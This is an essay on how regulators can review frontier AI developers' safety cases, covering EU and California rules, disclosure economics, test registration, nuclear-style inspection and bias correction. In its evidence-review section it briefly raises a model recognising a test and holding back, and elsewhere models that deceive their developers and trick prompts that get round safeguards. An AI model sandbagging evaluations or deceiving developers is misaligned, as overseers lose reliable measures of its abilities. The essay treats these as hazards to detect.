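Before a model can serve as a reference model, its developer must have judged its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, but the Office need not have agreed with the report. If the first assessment was too lenient, the mistake carries over to every model that relies on it. A regulator with limited staff should therefore check reference models first.

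This route is much easier for L than for S because a developer needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. The chapter presumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models. It presumes the same for someone else's model only if the developer has all the information a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). L can choose among its earlier models, but S is releasing its first, and L won't hand over the parameters of a commercial product. S could download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but might still lack details of how its maker trained it. So S may have to pay for a full external evaluation of a model weaker than one L has been selling for a year.

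The AI Office could narrow this gap by persuading makers of open-weight models to supply the missing details, in confidence if necessary. The chapter already encourages developers to agree to share such information. It would be a mistake to accept a looser comparison, in which S merely pointed to equally dangerous models from its rivals, because each developer could then use the others' lapses to excuse its own. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that it would accept such arguments only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026).

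### California's revenue threshold

California's SB 53 classifies developers by both computing power and revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It counts as a large frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

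A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A frontier developer with less revenue must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. A regulator would learn almost nothing from this about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The smaller developer must still report serious incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

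Legislators introduced the revenue test in July 2025 at $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September they had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million in response to opposition. The enacted law kept the $500 million threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California still faces.

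Revenue is an odd measure of what a developer can afford, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet on sale would count as small. If a small developer trained a model above both computing thresholds, the EU would expect a full risk assessment and a somewhat shorter Model Report, while California would expect little more than a product description.

### Exempt, scale or subsidise

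The argument for relief starts from fixed costs. Suppose a complete submission costs any developer €3 million. That is 0.03% of revenue for L, which earns €10 billion a year, and 15% for S, which earns €20 million. S might give up or sell itself to L. The market would then have fewer developers, more people would depend on the same models and be exposed to the same faults, and regulators would have fewer firms that might depart from the industry's shared position.

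The argument against relief is that harm depends on the model and its use. Suppose a test costs €2 million and has a 1% chance of uncovering a fault that would otherwise cause €1 billion of harm. On average it prevents €10 million of harm, so it is worth running. The developer's revenue doesn't affect this calculation. Even if S can't afford the test, society loses more by skipping it than by paying for it.

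Supporters of relief can reply that small firms tend to have fewer users. If S has a tenth as many users as L and the harm is proportional to their number, the test prevents only €1 million of harm on average, which is less than its €2 million cost. This is a good argument for lighter testing of some risks, but it supports relief for any model with few users, whatever the size of its developer. It also fails where one user could cause a disaster, as with a biological weapon, or where S publishes the model's parameters and anyone can run a copy.

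Exempting firms by size is therefore the weakest of the three options, although it is the cheapest to administer. It also gives developers a reason to structure their businesses to stay below the threshold. California limits this by counting affiliates' revenue, but a large company could still finance a small developer or buy its services without becoming an affiliate.

Scaling the paperwork to a developer's size is reasonable as long as regulators cut explanation and not evidence. The savings may be modest, because testing a frontier model well probably costs far more than writing about it. Some paperwork can also be made cheaper for all developers without losing content. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has put a template for the Code's framework and model reports into the public domain. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the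 Path of Least Resistance*, argued for making evaluations and reports standard enough that regulators in several countries would accept them, so that a firm would not need a separate package for each.

Regulators can deal with the expensive part by keeping the requirement and subsidising the work. The Code lets S ask for help with external evaluation, but the AI Office "may" provide it and doesn't have to, so S can't count on it when planning a release. The Office's 40 safety staff also have their own reviews to do. California plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for AI research and safety testing, but by law even the planning depends on funding.

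A subsidy uses public money to help a private company get its product to market, and a regulator that has helped prepare the evidence may be reluctant to reject it. Governments can reduce both problems by lending the money against future sales, paying the evaluator directly and keeping the officials who arrange the help out of the review. The money should cover testing but not fixing the problems that the tests find. A developer of any size that can't or won't pay to fix a dangerous model shouldn't release it.

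### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring developers to disclose every result can discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test its product and disclose the results unless disclosure is mandatory.

The five equally common grades of safety from the earlier example show why. Suppose the regulator allows the release of any model it believes to be grade 3 or better, testing is free, and the developer doesn't yet know its model's grade. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer with no results looks the same as one that is hiding bad results, so the regulator assumes the worst. The developer therefore tests, which gives it a 60% chance of release. Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose every result and the regulator can enforce it. A developer with no results must have run no tests,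 so the regulator can only assume the average grade, 3, and allows the release. Testing would cut the chance of release from 100% to 60%, so the developer prefers not to test.

Testing frontier models is expensive. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms whose testing costs differ and can't be observed by customers. A firm that discloses nothing may have bad results or may have found the test too expensive, so customers can no longer conclude from its silence that it had the worst results.

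Suppose that disclosure is voluntary and that half of all developers, mostly small ones like S, can't afford to test. The other half test, but those whose models get grade 1 or 2 don't disclose the result. The models without a disclosed grade then have an average grade of about 2.6. This makes an untested model from S, whose expected grade is 3, look worse than it should, and a grade 1 model from L look much better. Because developers like S can't afford to test, L has an excuse for not disclosing a grade. A regulator that knows L can afford the test should not accept that excuse.

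Polinsky and Shavell found that firms learn more about their products when they are allowed to hide bad results, and that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure loses its disadvantage if the state can also regulate testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. An AI regulator that specified every test would leave similar gaps, and new models would soon make its list out of date.

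Economists also disagree about whether less testing is a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure encourages people to gather too much information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. But his result assumes that buyer and seller know equally little before anyone investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when the seller knows more from the start, and that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI developers usually know more from the start. Their models can also harm people who take no part in the sale, so there is less reason to worry about too much testing.

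The EU Code avoids most of the problem by requiring tests as well as disclosure. Developers must run evaluations that suit each risk, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. SB 53 is more vulnerable to the problem because large developers summarise the assessments their own frameworks call for, so a developer that plans fewer assessments has less to disclose.

Even in the EU, developers can avoid an optional test that an engineer wants to run on a hunch. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, found that if a party reporting its findings can prove at least some good news, it can gain only by choosing what not to learn, even if it has some room to misreport. Regulators should therefore make it safe to find problems, for example by not penalising a developer for a fault that it discovered, reported and fixed before release. They should also treat an obvious gap in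 a large developer's testing as a reason to order the missing test.

### Registering tests and declaring choices

Medical researchers register drug trials before they begin, so that others can notice if disappointing results go unreported. An AI developer could do the same by giving the regulator a dated description of each test before running it, including the model version, the tools the model will have, the scoring method and the stopping rule. If a large developer planned 40 tests and submitted only ten results, the regulator would notice.

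Developers could get round a rule that tests be registered in advance by running a test privately and registering it only once they knew the model would pass. Computing logs or employees could expose them, but that risk won't always deter them. Registering every test would also be impractical, because developers run many automated tests during training, and having to fill in a form before each one would discourage the curiosity that regulators should encourage. A better rule would require developers to register only the tests their safety case relies on. They could run other tests freely, provided their systems logged them automatically and the regulator could see the log.

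Registration doesn't improve a badly chosen test. It wouldn't have stopped Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who hid nothing and won by his choice of method. The regulator therefore needs time to object to a registered test or add one of its own, and S may need help to run any added tests.

The rule for stopping matters because test results vary from run to run. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. A pass on a single run is 4.5 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the developer may run the test up to five times and stop at the first pass, an unsafe model will pass 67% of the time, and a reported pass is only about 1.5 times as likely from a safe model. A regulator that sees the failed runs can allow for them, so a declared stopping rule is most useful when the regulator can't be sure it has seen every run. The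 Code already requires developers to describe and justify when they will run lighter tests, such as after a given amount of training, but it has no equivalent rule about when to stop repeating a test.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a broader duty to declare such choices. The AI Office would keep a public list of the stages at which developers make judgements that science alone can't settle, including when to stop testing. Developers would record what they decided at each stage and why, but the Office wouldn't dictate the decision. In one of the paper's examples, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during testing, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it risks overstating the danger, but a developer that counted refusals as failures would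 report a lower, more reassuring score for the same behaviour.

A common list would let the regulator see that L and S had scored refusals differently before it compared their results. It would also take S little work, since S has already made these decisions and would only need to write them down. But developers may copy one another's wording, or all make the same bad choice so that none stands out. The AI Office could start with the few choices that change a score directly, such as how to count refusals, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. It could also ask developers to rescore their results under the alternative where they can.

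## Examining the argument and its evidence

A developer's results may not support its claim, even when it submits all of them and declares the choices behind them. Britain's nuclear and offshore regulators have decades of practice at checking whether results support a claim. Hudson's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* reports that operating an offshore installation without a safety case approved by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) became an offence after November 1995. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites and publishes its instructions to inspectors. An AI regulator could follow much the same steps.

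Suppose Developer L claims that its new model gives novices no material help with biological weapons.

### Fixing the claim and listing the hazards

The reviewer should first make the claim specific enough to be proved false. L could agree to claim that someone with no laboratory training, using the public model with its safeguards on for eight weeks, is at most five percentage points more likely to complete any of six listed stages of the work than someone using ordinary internet search. This wording makes clear that the claim doesn't cover trained biologists, customers with looser safeguards or anyone who steals a copy of the model. ONR's *Safety cases* similarly requires nuclear operators to state the boundaries of a case and any assumptions or time limits on its validity.

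The reviewer should write their own list of hazards before reading L's. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, warns ONR's inspectors against passive reading. They should work out what a good submission would cover before reading much of the actual one, and then compare the two. This helps catch omissions, which are often the most serious faults in a submission and the hardest to notice while reading it.

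For L's model, the reviewer might list tasks such as explaining published methods, working out why an experiment failed, planning a whole project, and directing other software that orders supplies. The list should also include ways around the safeguards, such as trick prompts, retraining and theft. If L tested only whether the model can explain published methods, the reviewer knows what to ask about next. L may have a good reason for leaving something out, but it now has to state that reason.

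The quality of an independent hazard list depends on who writes it. Nuclear inspectors can draw on "relevant good practice", meaning measures that earlier assessments found adequate, and frontier AI has much less of that. But an AI regulator sees submissions from many developers, so it can add the hazards one developer finds to the list it uses for the next. This would probably help most with Developer S, whose eight safety staff are likely to have thought of fewer hazards than L's 300.

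### Testing the link between evidence and claim

Next the reviewer traces the claim to its evidence. L ran a trial in which 100 novices attempted a harmless task that resembles one of the six stages. Five of the 50 who used only internet search succeeded, as did six of the 50 who also had the model. L argues that a gap of one person is negligible. For the other five stages, L relies on an expert's opinion that the tested stage is the hardest, so the reviewer already knows that most of the claim rests on that opinion.

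The reviewer then looks for reasons the claim could be false, starting with whether this trial would have detected any help the model gave. The measured gain is two percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +14. The trial can't rule out that the model raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 24%, far beyond the promised five points. If the model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. With 200 people in each group, it would do so about 80% of the time. Showing with reasonable confidence that the gain is below five points would take roughly 500 people in each group, which L might be able to afford but S could not.

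The result could have other explanations. The participants may have given up sooner than a determined attacker would. The model may have recognised the test and held back. It may also have refused to answer, in which case the result depends on the safeguards and the reviewer should find out how easily someone could get round them.

Even a sound result may not carry over to real use. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that developers' evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard public release. They have less consistently covered settings such as trusted-access programmes, which give selected customers special access. The paper also found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare.

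The product may also differ from its description. Dallas advises inspectors to check claims against the actual plant, preferably by visiting, because a document may describe what the operator intended but never fully achieved. For L's model, that means using the released product and checking that the safeguards work on every route customers can use to access it. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. This would make such checks easier.

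Finally, the reviewer records what remains unanswered.

| Open question | Why it matters | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Could the true gain exceed five points? | The trial can't exclude a gain of 14 points | A larger trial, or several trials combined |
| Would the other five stages give the same result? | One expert's opinion supports them all | Tests of the stages most likely to differ |
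| Was the model holding back? | The result would then understate its abilities | Tests designed to look like ordinary use |
| Do selected customers have weaker safeguards? | L's claim covers only the public version | A separate claim and tests for that version |

Dallas considers written records essential because an accident may happen long after the review. A record also stops a developer from treating a question as closed just because nobody has mentioned it for a while.

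### What inspectors sample, and what they may reject

ONR's inspectors seldom assess a whole submission. They review the main claims and arguments broadly, then sample mostly from areas that are important, new or uncertain. Dallas recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it through every layer of supporting documents. For example, a reviewer could take L's claim that its model refuses 99% of dangerous biology questions and ask who wrote the questions, how L scored the answers, and what the original logs contain.

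Dallas thinks three or four samples are enough for most inspections, provided the inspector chooses them. So few samples can easily miss isolated false results. If four of L's 40 results were false, four random checks would miss them all about 64% of the time. But careless work usually leaves traces throughout a file, and examining a sample in depth is a good way to expose it. An inspector who finds one weakness should assume there are more like it and check further samples for that weakness alone. When time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples and examine each as deeply as before.

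Inspectors often hear an assurance in a meeting without seeing evidence for it. They may accept it if, for example, the case would stand without it, or it is a plain matter of fact from someone with direct knowledge. They should record who gave it. If the assurance is central to the case, the operator has to supply evidence, even if that means repeating the original work. So if L's head of biology says nobody has ever got past the safeguards, the reviewer should ask for the records of the attempts.

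Under the 2014 edition of its safety assessment principles, revised in 2020, ONR also expects an operator that can't show the absence of a radiological hazard to assume one of an appropriate size. An AI regulator could adopt the same default for biology. If L can't show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the reviewer should assume the model has it and judge the safeguards on that basis.

A new edition of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's safety principles was due in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), treats a yearly risk above one in 100,000 of an accident killing 100 or more people as unacceptable. Inspectors stop seeking improvements when the risk is below one in ten million, provided the estimate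 is credible. The AI safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues used the same figure, but a nuclear inspector would still seek improvements, because tests of an AI model can't make that estimate credible.

Inspectors may reject a submission for poor presentation or structure, as well as for weak evidence. Dallas tells them not to be "unduly reticent" about doing so, but they must identify the specific shortfalls. They should also remember that operators write safety cases mainly for their own staff. Formal assessments get a green, amber or red rating. The inspector considers withholding permission for an amber case, and ONR withholds it for a red one.

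The rating applies to the case as the operator formally submitted it, so the operator gets no credit for improvements that inspectors had to request. The same rule would be useful for AI because it would show whether a developer's own review process works. ONR doesn't rate drafts that operators send for early discussion. A similar exemption would let S ask for advice without being penalised for needing it.

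Operators may also press inspectors to finish quickly. Dallas allows this pressure to affect which case an inspector takes first, but not how thoroughly the inspector examines it. According to HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2022), the official managing an offshore assessment considers postponing the decision if the operator answers a query late or inadequately. A slow answer can therefore leave the operator waiting longer. A developer in the EU can already be selling its model while the AI Office waits for answers, so it has less reason to hurry unless the Office sets deadlines and enforces them.

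### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. When BAE Systems handed the work over, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% unclassified.

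ONR gives its inspectors a reprint of Haddon-Cave's list of faults in safety cases. He criticised safety cases that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and long documents that seemed meant to justify a consultant's invoice. Some owners had hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The Nimrod's original safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, and staff at the aircraft's base, RAF Kinloss, didn't know it existed. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance.

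The point about auditors is a warning for Illinois, where the yearly audits will cover compliance and internal controls. The point about consultants matters more for small developers. S may have to pay a consultant to write its safety case, and the result could look more professional than what its own staff would write. A reviewer can check whether S's engineers understand the main argument by asking them to explain it without the consultant present.

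Haddon-Cave also endorsed a list of seven traps from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, in which an organisation explains away a flaw because fixing it would be too expensive. Another is a diagram with a single box labelled to show that every hazard is acceptably controlled, when the detailed records are less tidy. Kelly also warned that complicated diagrams make people overconfident, and that organisations often have someone who can write a safety case but nobody skilled enough to challenge it.

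### Whether safety cases encourage bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objected to the practice of arguing that a system is safe in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook or explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She argued that safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, since people are more likely to find what they are looking for.

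Defenders of safety cases reply that this bias affects any developer that judges its own product, whatever kind of document it submits. A written argument at least lets others see the developer's reasoning and challenge it. A good case should also be based on a search for hazards that began long before anyone wrote the conclusion.

This reply is convincing only if someone attacks the argument. In the Nimrod case, the people who could have done so shared the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Leveson's point is therefore a good reason for the reviewer to list hazards before reading the developer's list. The regulator could also assign one member of the review team to argue that the model is dangerous.

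Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Some writers on AI have since suggested that regulators review a risk case alongside the safety case. A developer that wrote both would have the same interest in each, so someone else should write the risk case.

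### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have proposed methods for calculating how confident a reviewer should be in a safety case from the reviewer's confidence in each of its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined these methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors had mostly shown an example in which the answer looked plausible, and Graydon and Holloway produced other examples in which it did not.

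Suppose L's argument has six steps, all of which must hold, and the reviewer is 85% confident in each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 38%. It could be as high as 85% if a single mistaken assumption would defeat them all, and it is only 10% if no two steps ever fail together. The reviewer rarely knows which of these figures is closest to the truth. The calculation also leaves out any hazard that L never considered, because no step in the argument covers it.

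Numbers such as the margin of error in L's trial are still useful for individual tests. Reviewers might also give a rough confidence for each step of the argument to find out where they disagree. But an overall figure such as "93% confident" would seem more precise than it is, and a developer that knew the formula could raise its score by adding easy steps or merging weak ones.

### When there is too much to read

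Legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different kind of failure in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law does little to discourage companies from sending far too many. A well-funded company can therefore gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical detail, while critics with less money can't keep up and may drop out. Wagner called this "information capture". It can happen even if the company doesn't intend it, because sending everything is also the cautious choice for its lawyers.

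Long safety cases also take a lot of work to review. Hudson says that assessing the first offshore cases was a huge undertaking for HSE. At ten minutes a page, a reviewer would need 100 hours to read L's 600 pages once, before checking any references, and about eight hours to read S's 50. The length of L's case may also hide a gap in its reasoning. Dallas advises caution about submissions with vast amounts of evidence and very little argument, and about those with vast amounts of argument and very little evidence.

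The regulator could limit the argument to, say, 40 pages and require L to link each claim to a particular item in an indexed file of evidence. It shouldn't limit the total length, because that would give L an excuse to leave out bad results. ONR similarly expects a main report that makes sense by itself and guides the reader to the rest. Dallas also suggests that the operator present its case at a meeting so that the inspector understands it faster. More pages are unlikely to help if L can't explain its main argument in an hour.

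AI has made long documents much easier to write. Since June 2026, ONR has expected operators to disclose where they used AI to draft a safety case, compile its arguments or carry out analysis. AI developers should do the same, particularly if they used the model under review to help write the case for its release.

### Borrowing the form without the hazard analysis

Safety cases for AI may have a more basic weakness. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and diagrams of safety cases while neglecting the work that should come first. Engineers in older industries begin by defining the system and identifying the events that could cause harm. They then remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and decide who will accept the risk that remains. They record this work in the safety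 case and update it as the system changes, until the system is retired.

Many of the AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues examined start only after the developer has finished the model. The developer then tests it for dangerous abilities or behaviour and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing serious. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. They warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

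They also criticise the way AI researchers choose hazards. Some papers consider only disasters that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. In safety engineering, giving a model a goal that doesn't quite match what the developer intended is a hazard from the start. A developer that counts only disasters might ignore the mismatch until it had grown much more dangerous.

For L's biological claim, a full hazard analysis would begin with the training data. L would ask first whether it could remove dangerous material, then whether further training could make the model refuse harmful requests, and finally what other safeguards it needed because that training is imperfect. L would also record the remaining risk and name the person who accepted it. The reviewer could then ask why L rejected a safer option, which can't be learned from tests of the finished model.

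This criticism is largely fair, but it applies more to some work than others. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers briefly discuss development and monitoring, and that developers already publish evaluations and accounts of how they reduced risks. They also accept that many of the numerical methods from older industries may not work for frontier AI. Their example covers only two hazards: models that deceive their developers, and biological and similar weapons. It is an illustration, so it can't show that their approach makes AI safer.

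Their approach does suggest that a regulator could ask any developer for a dated log of the hazards it considered, what it did about each, and what it decided not to do. A team of eight can keep such a log without much work, and a log that covers development from the start is much harder to invent afterwards than a polished argument. ONR sees it as a symptom of a poor safety case when an operator adds justifications after making its decisions.

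### When rivals already pose the same risk

L may answer the reviewer's doubts by arguing that other companies already offer models that give novices just as much help, so one more makes little difference. This is sometimes a serious argument. If anyone can download an equally capable model that nobody can recall, refusing L's model would deprive its users of the benefits and might prevent very little harm.

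But small additions to risk accumulate. Suppose each company's safeguards have an independent 10% chance of failing against a determined attacker. The first model creates a 10% chance that the attacker gets help. The second raises that chance by nine percentage points and the fifth by 6.6, so each later developer can truthfully say that it adds less risk than the one before. Together, the five models create a 41% chance. The argument is stronger if the same trick works on every model, because an additional model then gives the attacker few new opportunities.

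The comparison can also weaken the original claim even if the wording stays the same. L promised that its model adds at most five points to what a novice could do with ordinary internet search. If "ordinary internet search" comes to include rivals' chatbots, L can keep that promise more easily as the whole industry becomes more dangerous. The reviewer should therefore fix the baseline at the start and ask for results against both that baseline and one that includes rivals' chatbots.

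Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks as "marginal-risk clauses", which cover cases where a developer might change its approach to safety because competitors are releasing more capable and possibly unsafe models. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to reserve these clauses for exceptional circumstances and called for appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

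Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, reported stricter conditions. A developer would have to identify the rival model and document the checks it still carries out, and the AI Office could reject its evidence. The Office had not yet decided how to judge whether the rival's model was less safe. These details don't appear in CADE's summary, so developers shouldn't assume they are final.

A developer that relies on the comparison should have to hand over its tests of the rival's model, whatever method the AI Office chooses. Tests good enough to excuse L may also justify investigating the rival.

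## Correcting for a developer's known bias

After checking the argument, a reviewer will still have some figures that only the developer could produce. Discarding them would waste information, but taking them at face value would reward exaggeration. The obvious compromise is to mark them down by the amount the developer usually overstates. If Developer L's safety scores usually turn out ten points too high, the regulator can subtract ten.

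Subtracting a known bias from a developer's report gives the right answer only if the regulator knows the direction and size of the bias, the bias stays the same once the regulator starts correcting for it, and the report still varies with the truth. The bathroom scale in the earlier example meets all three conditions, but a developer's report may meet none.

### When subtraction goes wrong

Suppose the regulator knows only that L's scores are between zero and 20 points too high. Subtracting ten may be right on average, but it could leave any particular score up to ten points too high or too low. Sometimes even the direction of the bias is unclear. OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's refusal cautiously, for example, so a regulator that automatically marked down the company's safety figures could have moved that one further from the truth.

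The bias may also change. Crawford and Sobel's model implies that a developer that loses nothing by exaggerating will cancel out any correction it expects. Even without deceit, last year's correction would be wrong if L hired a more careful testing team or a rival's launch put the existing team under pressure.

Finally, a scale that always shows 80 kilos is useless even to someone who knows its average error. Stock analysts came close to this in the 1990s. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, reports that analysts' "buy" recommendations outnumbered their "sell" recommendations by about six to one early in the decade and 50 to one by its end. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy". Investors could have known exactly how optimistic analysts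 were on average and still learned little from a "buy" rating. An AI test has the same fault if safe and unsafe models all score between 98 and 100, because subtracting five points just moves them all to between 93 and 95.

### How much a corrected report should count

The usual statistical model treats a report as a sum:

report = truth + bias + noise

Noise is chance error, which would differ if L repeated the test. Suppose that before reading L's report, the regulator expects a model of this kind to have a safety score of 50, with a standard deviation of ten points. The noise has a standard deviation of five points. If ten points count as one unit, the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 1 for the regulator's prior estimate and 0.25 for the noise.

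If the truth, bias and noise follow bell curves and are unrelated, the regulator should subtract the expected bias and then move part of the way from its prior estimate to the result. The fraction it moves is the weight of the report:

weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + bias variance + noise variance)

Suppose L reports 75 and the regulator knows that L's bias is exactly ten points, so the corrected score is 65. The bias variance is zero, which makes the weight 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80. The regulator therefore moves its estimate 80% of the way from 50 to 65, to 62. It doesn't move the estimate all the way because an unusually good score is probably due partly to luck.

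Now suppose L's bias averages ten points but has a standard deviation of ten. The weight falls to 1 ÷ 2.25, or 0.44, and the estimate is about 57. If the regulator requires an estimate of at least 60, L passes in the first case and fails in the second, even though it submitted the same report and the regulator subtracted the same amount.

| Standard deviation of the bias | Weight of one report | Weight of the average of ten reports | Most that any number of reports can earn |
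|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known exactly) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5 points | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 10 points | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 20 points | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Averaging more reports from the same source reduces the noise but not the uncertainty about the source's bias. This matters when one developer can afford far more tests than another. If each developer's bias has a standard deviation of ten points and affects all its tests equally, Developer S's five tests get a combined weight of 0.49 and Developer L's 40 tests get 0.50, so L's 35 extra tests add almost nothing. Two reports from sources with unrelated biases of the same size would get 0.62.

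### Exaggeration that a regulator can decode

A developer's bias can be predictable even though it isn't fixed like a scale's, since the developer chooses what to report. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) modifies Crawford and Sobel's model so that each extra point of exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the one before. The sender still exaggerates, but a receiver who understands the sender's incentives can infer the truth from the report.

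For example, suppose a developer wants the regulator to believe that its model is five points safer than it is, and that the developer loses v² ÷ 2 units by exaggerating by v points. The developer then exaggerates by about ten points. If the regulator subtracts ten, an eleventh point would gain the developer 9 units and lose it 10.5. Cutting the exaggeration to nine points would save 9.5 and lose 11. So the developer stays at ten, and the regulator recovers the true score. The exaggeration is smaller near the bottom of the scale, at nine points for a model whose true score is 14 and 9.9 for one whose true score is 36.

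This full decoding requires a scale with no upper limit. Kartik and colleagues note that if the scale has a maximum, decoding works only up to some point below it. Many AI safety scores are percentages, and a developer can't report that its model refuses more than 100% of dangerous requests. Models with true refusal rates of 96% and 99% might therefore both be reported as 100%.

The regulator also has to know how much a developer stands to lose by exaggerating, which may differ between large and small firms. The EU's maximum fine would cost L 3% of a year's revenue but S 75%, because the fixed limit of €15 million applies to S. If nothing else differed, S would have more to lose and would be expected to exaggerate less, so subtracting the same amount from both would be unfair to S. But S may also need the approval more, so the regulator can't assume that S is more honest.

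Exaggeration can also be predictable when lying carries no penalty, if some readers believe whatever they read. Kartik and colleagues considered a sender who cares about the average response of its audience. If a developer wants that average to be five points too high, and a quarter of its readers are credulous, it exaggerates by 20 points. Sophisticated readers subtract all 20 and credulous readers subtract nothing, so the average is five points too high, as the developer wanted.

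Something similar seems to happen in the stock market. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that large institutional traders allowed for analysts' upward bias, while small investors tended to take recommendations literally. A regulator that correctly adjusts for the bias in a safety case therefore protects itself but not the customers who read the developer's press release. If the regulator has good grounds for a lower figure than the developer's, it should publish that figure.

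### When the regulator doesn't know the motive

A regulator can't fully decode a safety case when it doesn't know how much the developer wants to exaggerate. Fischer and Verrecchia's *Reporting Bias* (2000) models this problem in company accounts. A manager can inflate reported earnings, though doing so has some downside for the manager, and investors don't know how much the manager gains from a higher share price. They can subtract the average inflation, but the variation around that average acts like extra noise, so they respond less to the report. The model gives a reason to include the variance of the bias in the weighting formula.

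Revealing motives can help others correct for bias. After American rules in 2006 made companies disclose more about managers' pay, investors responded more strongly to earnings reports from the affected companies than to those from others. An AI regulator could ask whether the people who sign a safety case receive bonuses for releasing the model on time. The answer could narrow the range of possible bias, though it wouldn't give the exact size.

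Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that an analyst cannot reveal everything if investors are at all uncertain about the analyst's incentives. An analyst who shares the investors' interests can credibly report bad news under certain conditions, but can never credibly report good news, because a biased analyst would report good news too. An honest AI developer with a very safe model has the same difficulty.

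Subtracting the same amount from every developer's reported score can fail an honest developer and pass one that exaggerates. Suppose the regulator requires a score of 60. A small developer, S, has a model with a true score of 62 and reports 62. A large developer, L, has a model with a true score of 58 and reports 68. The regulator can't tell which one exaggerates, so it subtracts five points, the average exaggeration, from both scores. It then rejects S at 57 and approves L at 63. Both decisions are wrong, and S now has a reason to exaggerate next time.

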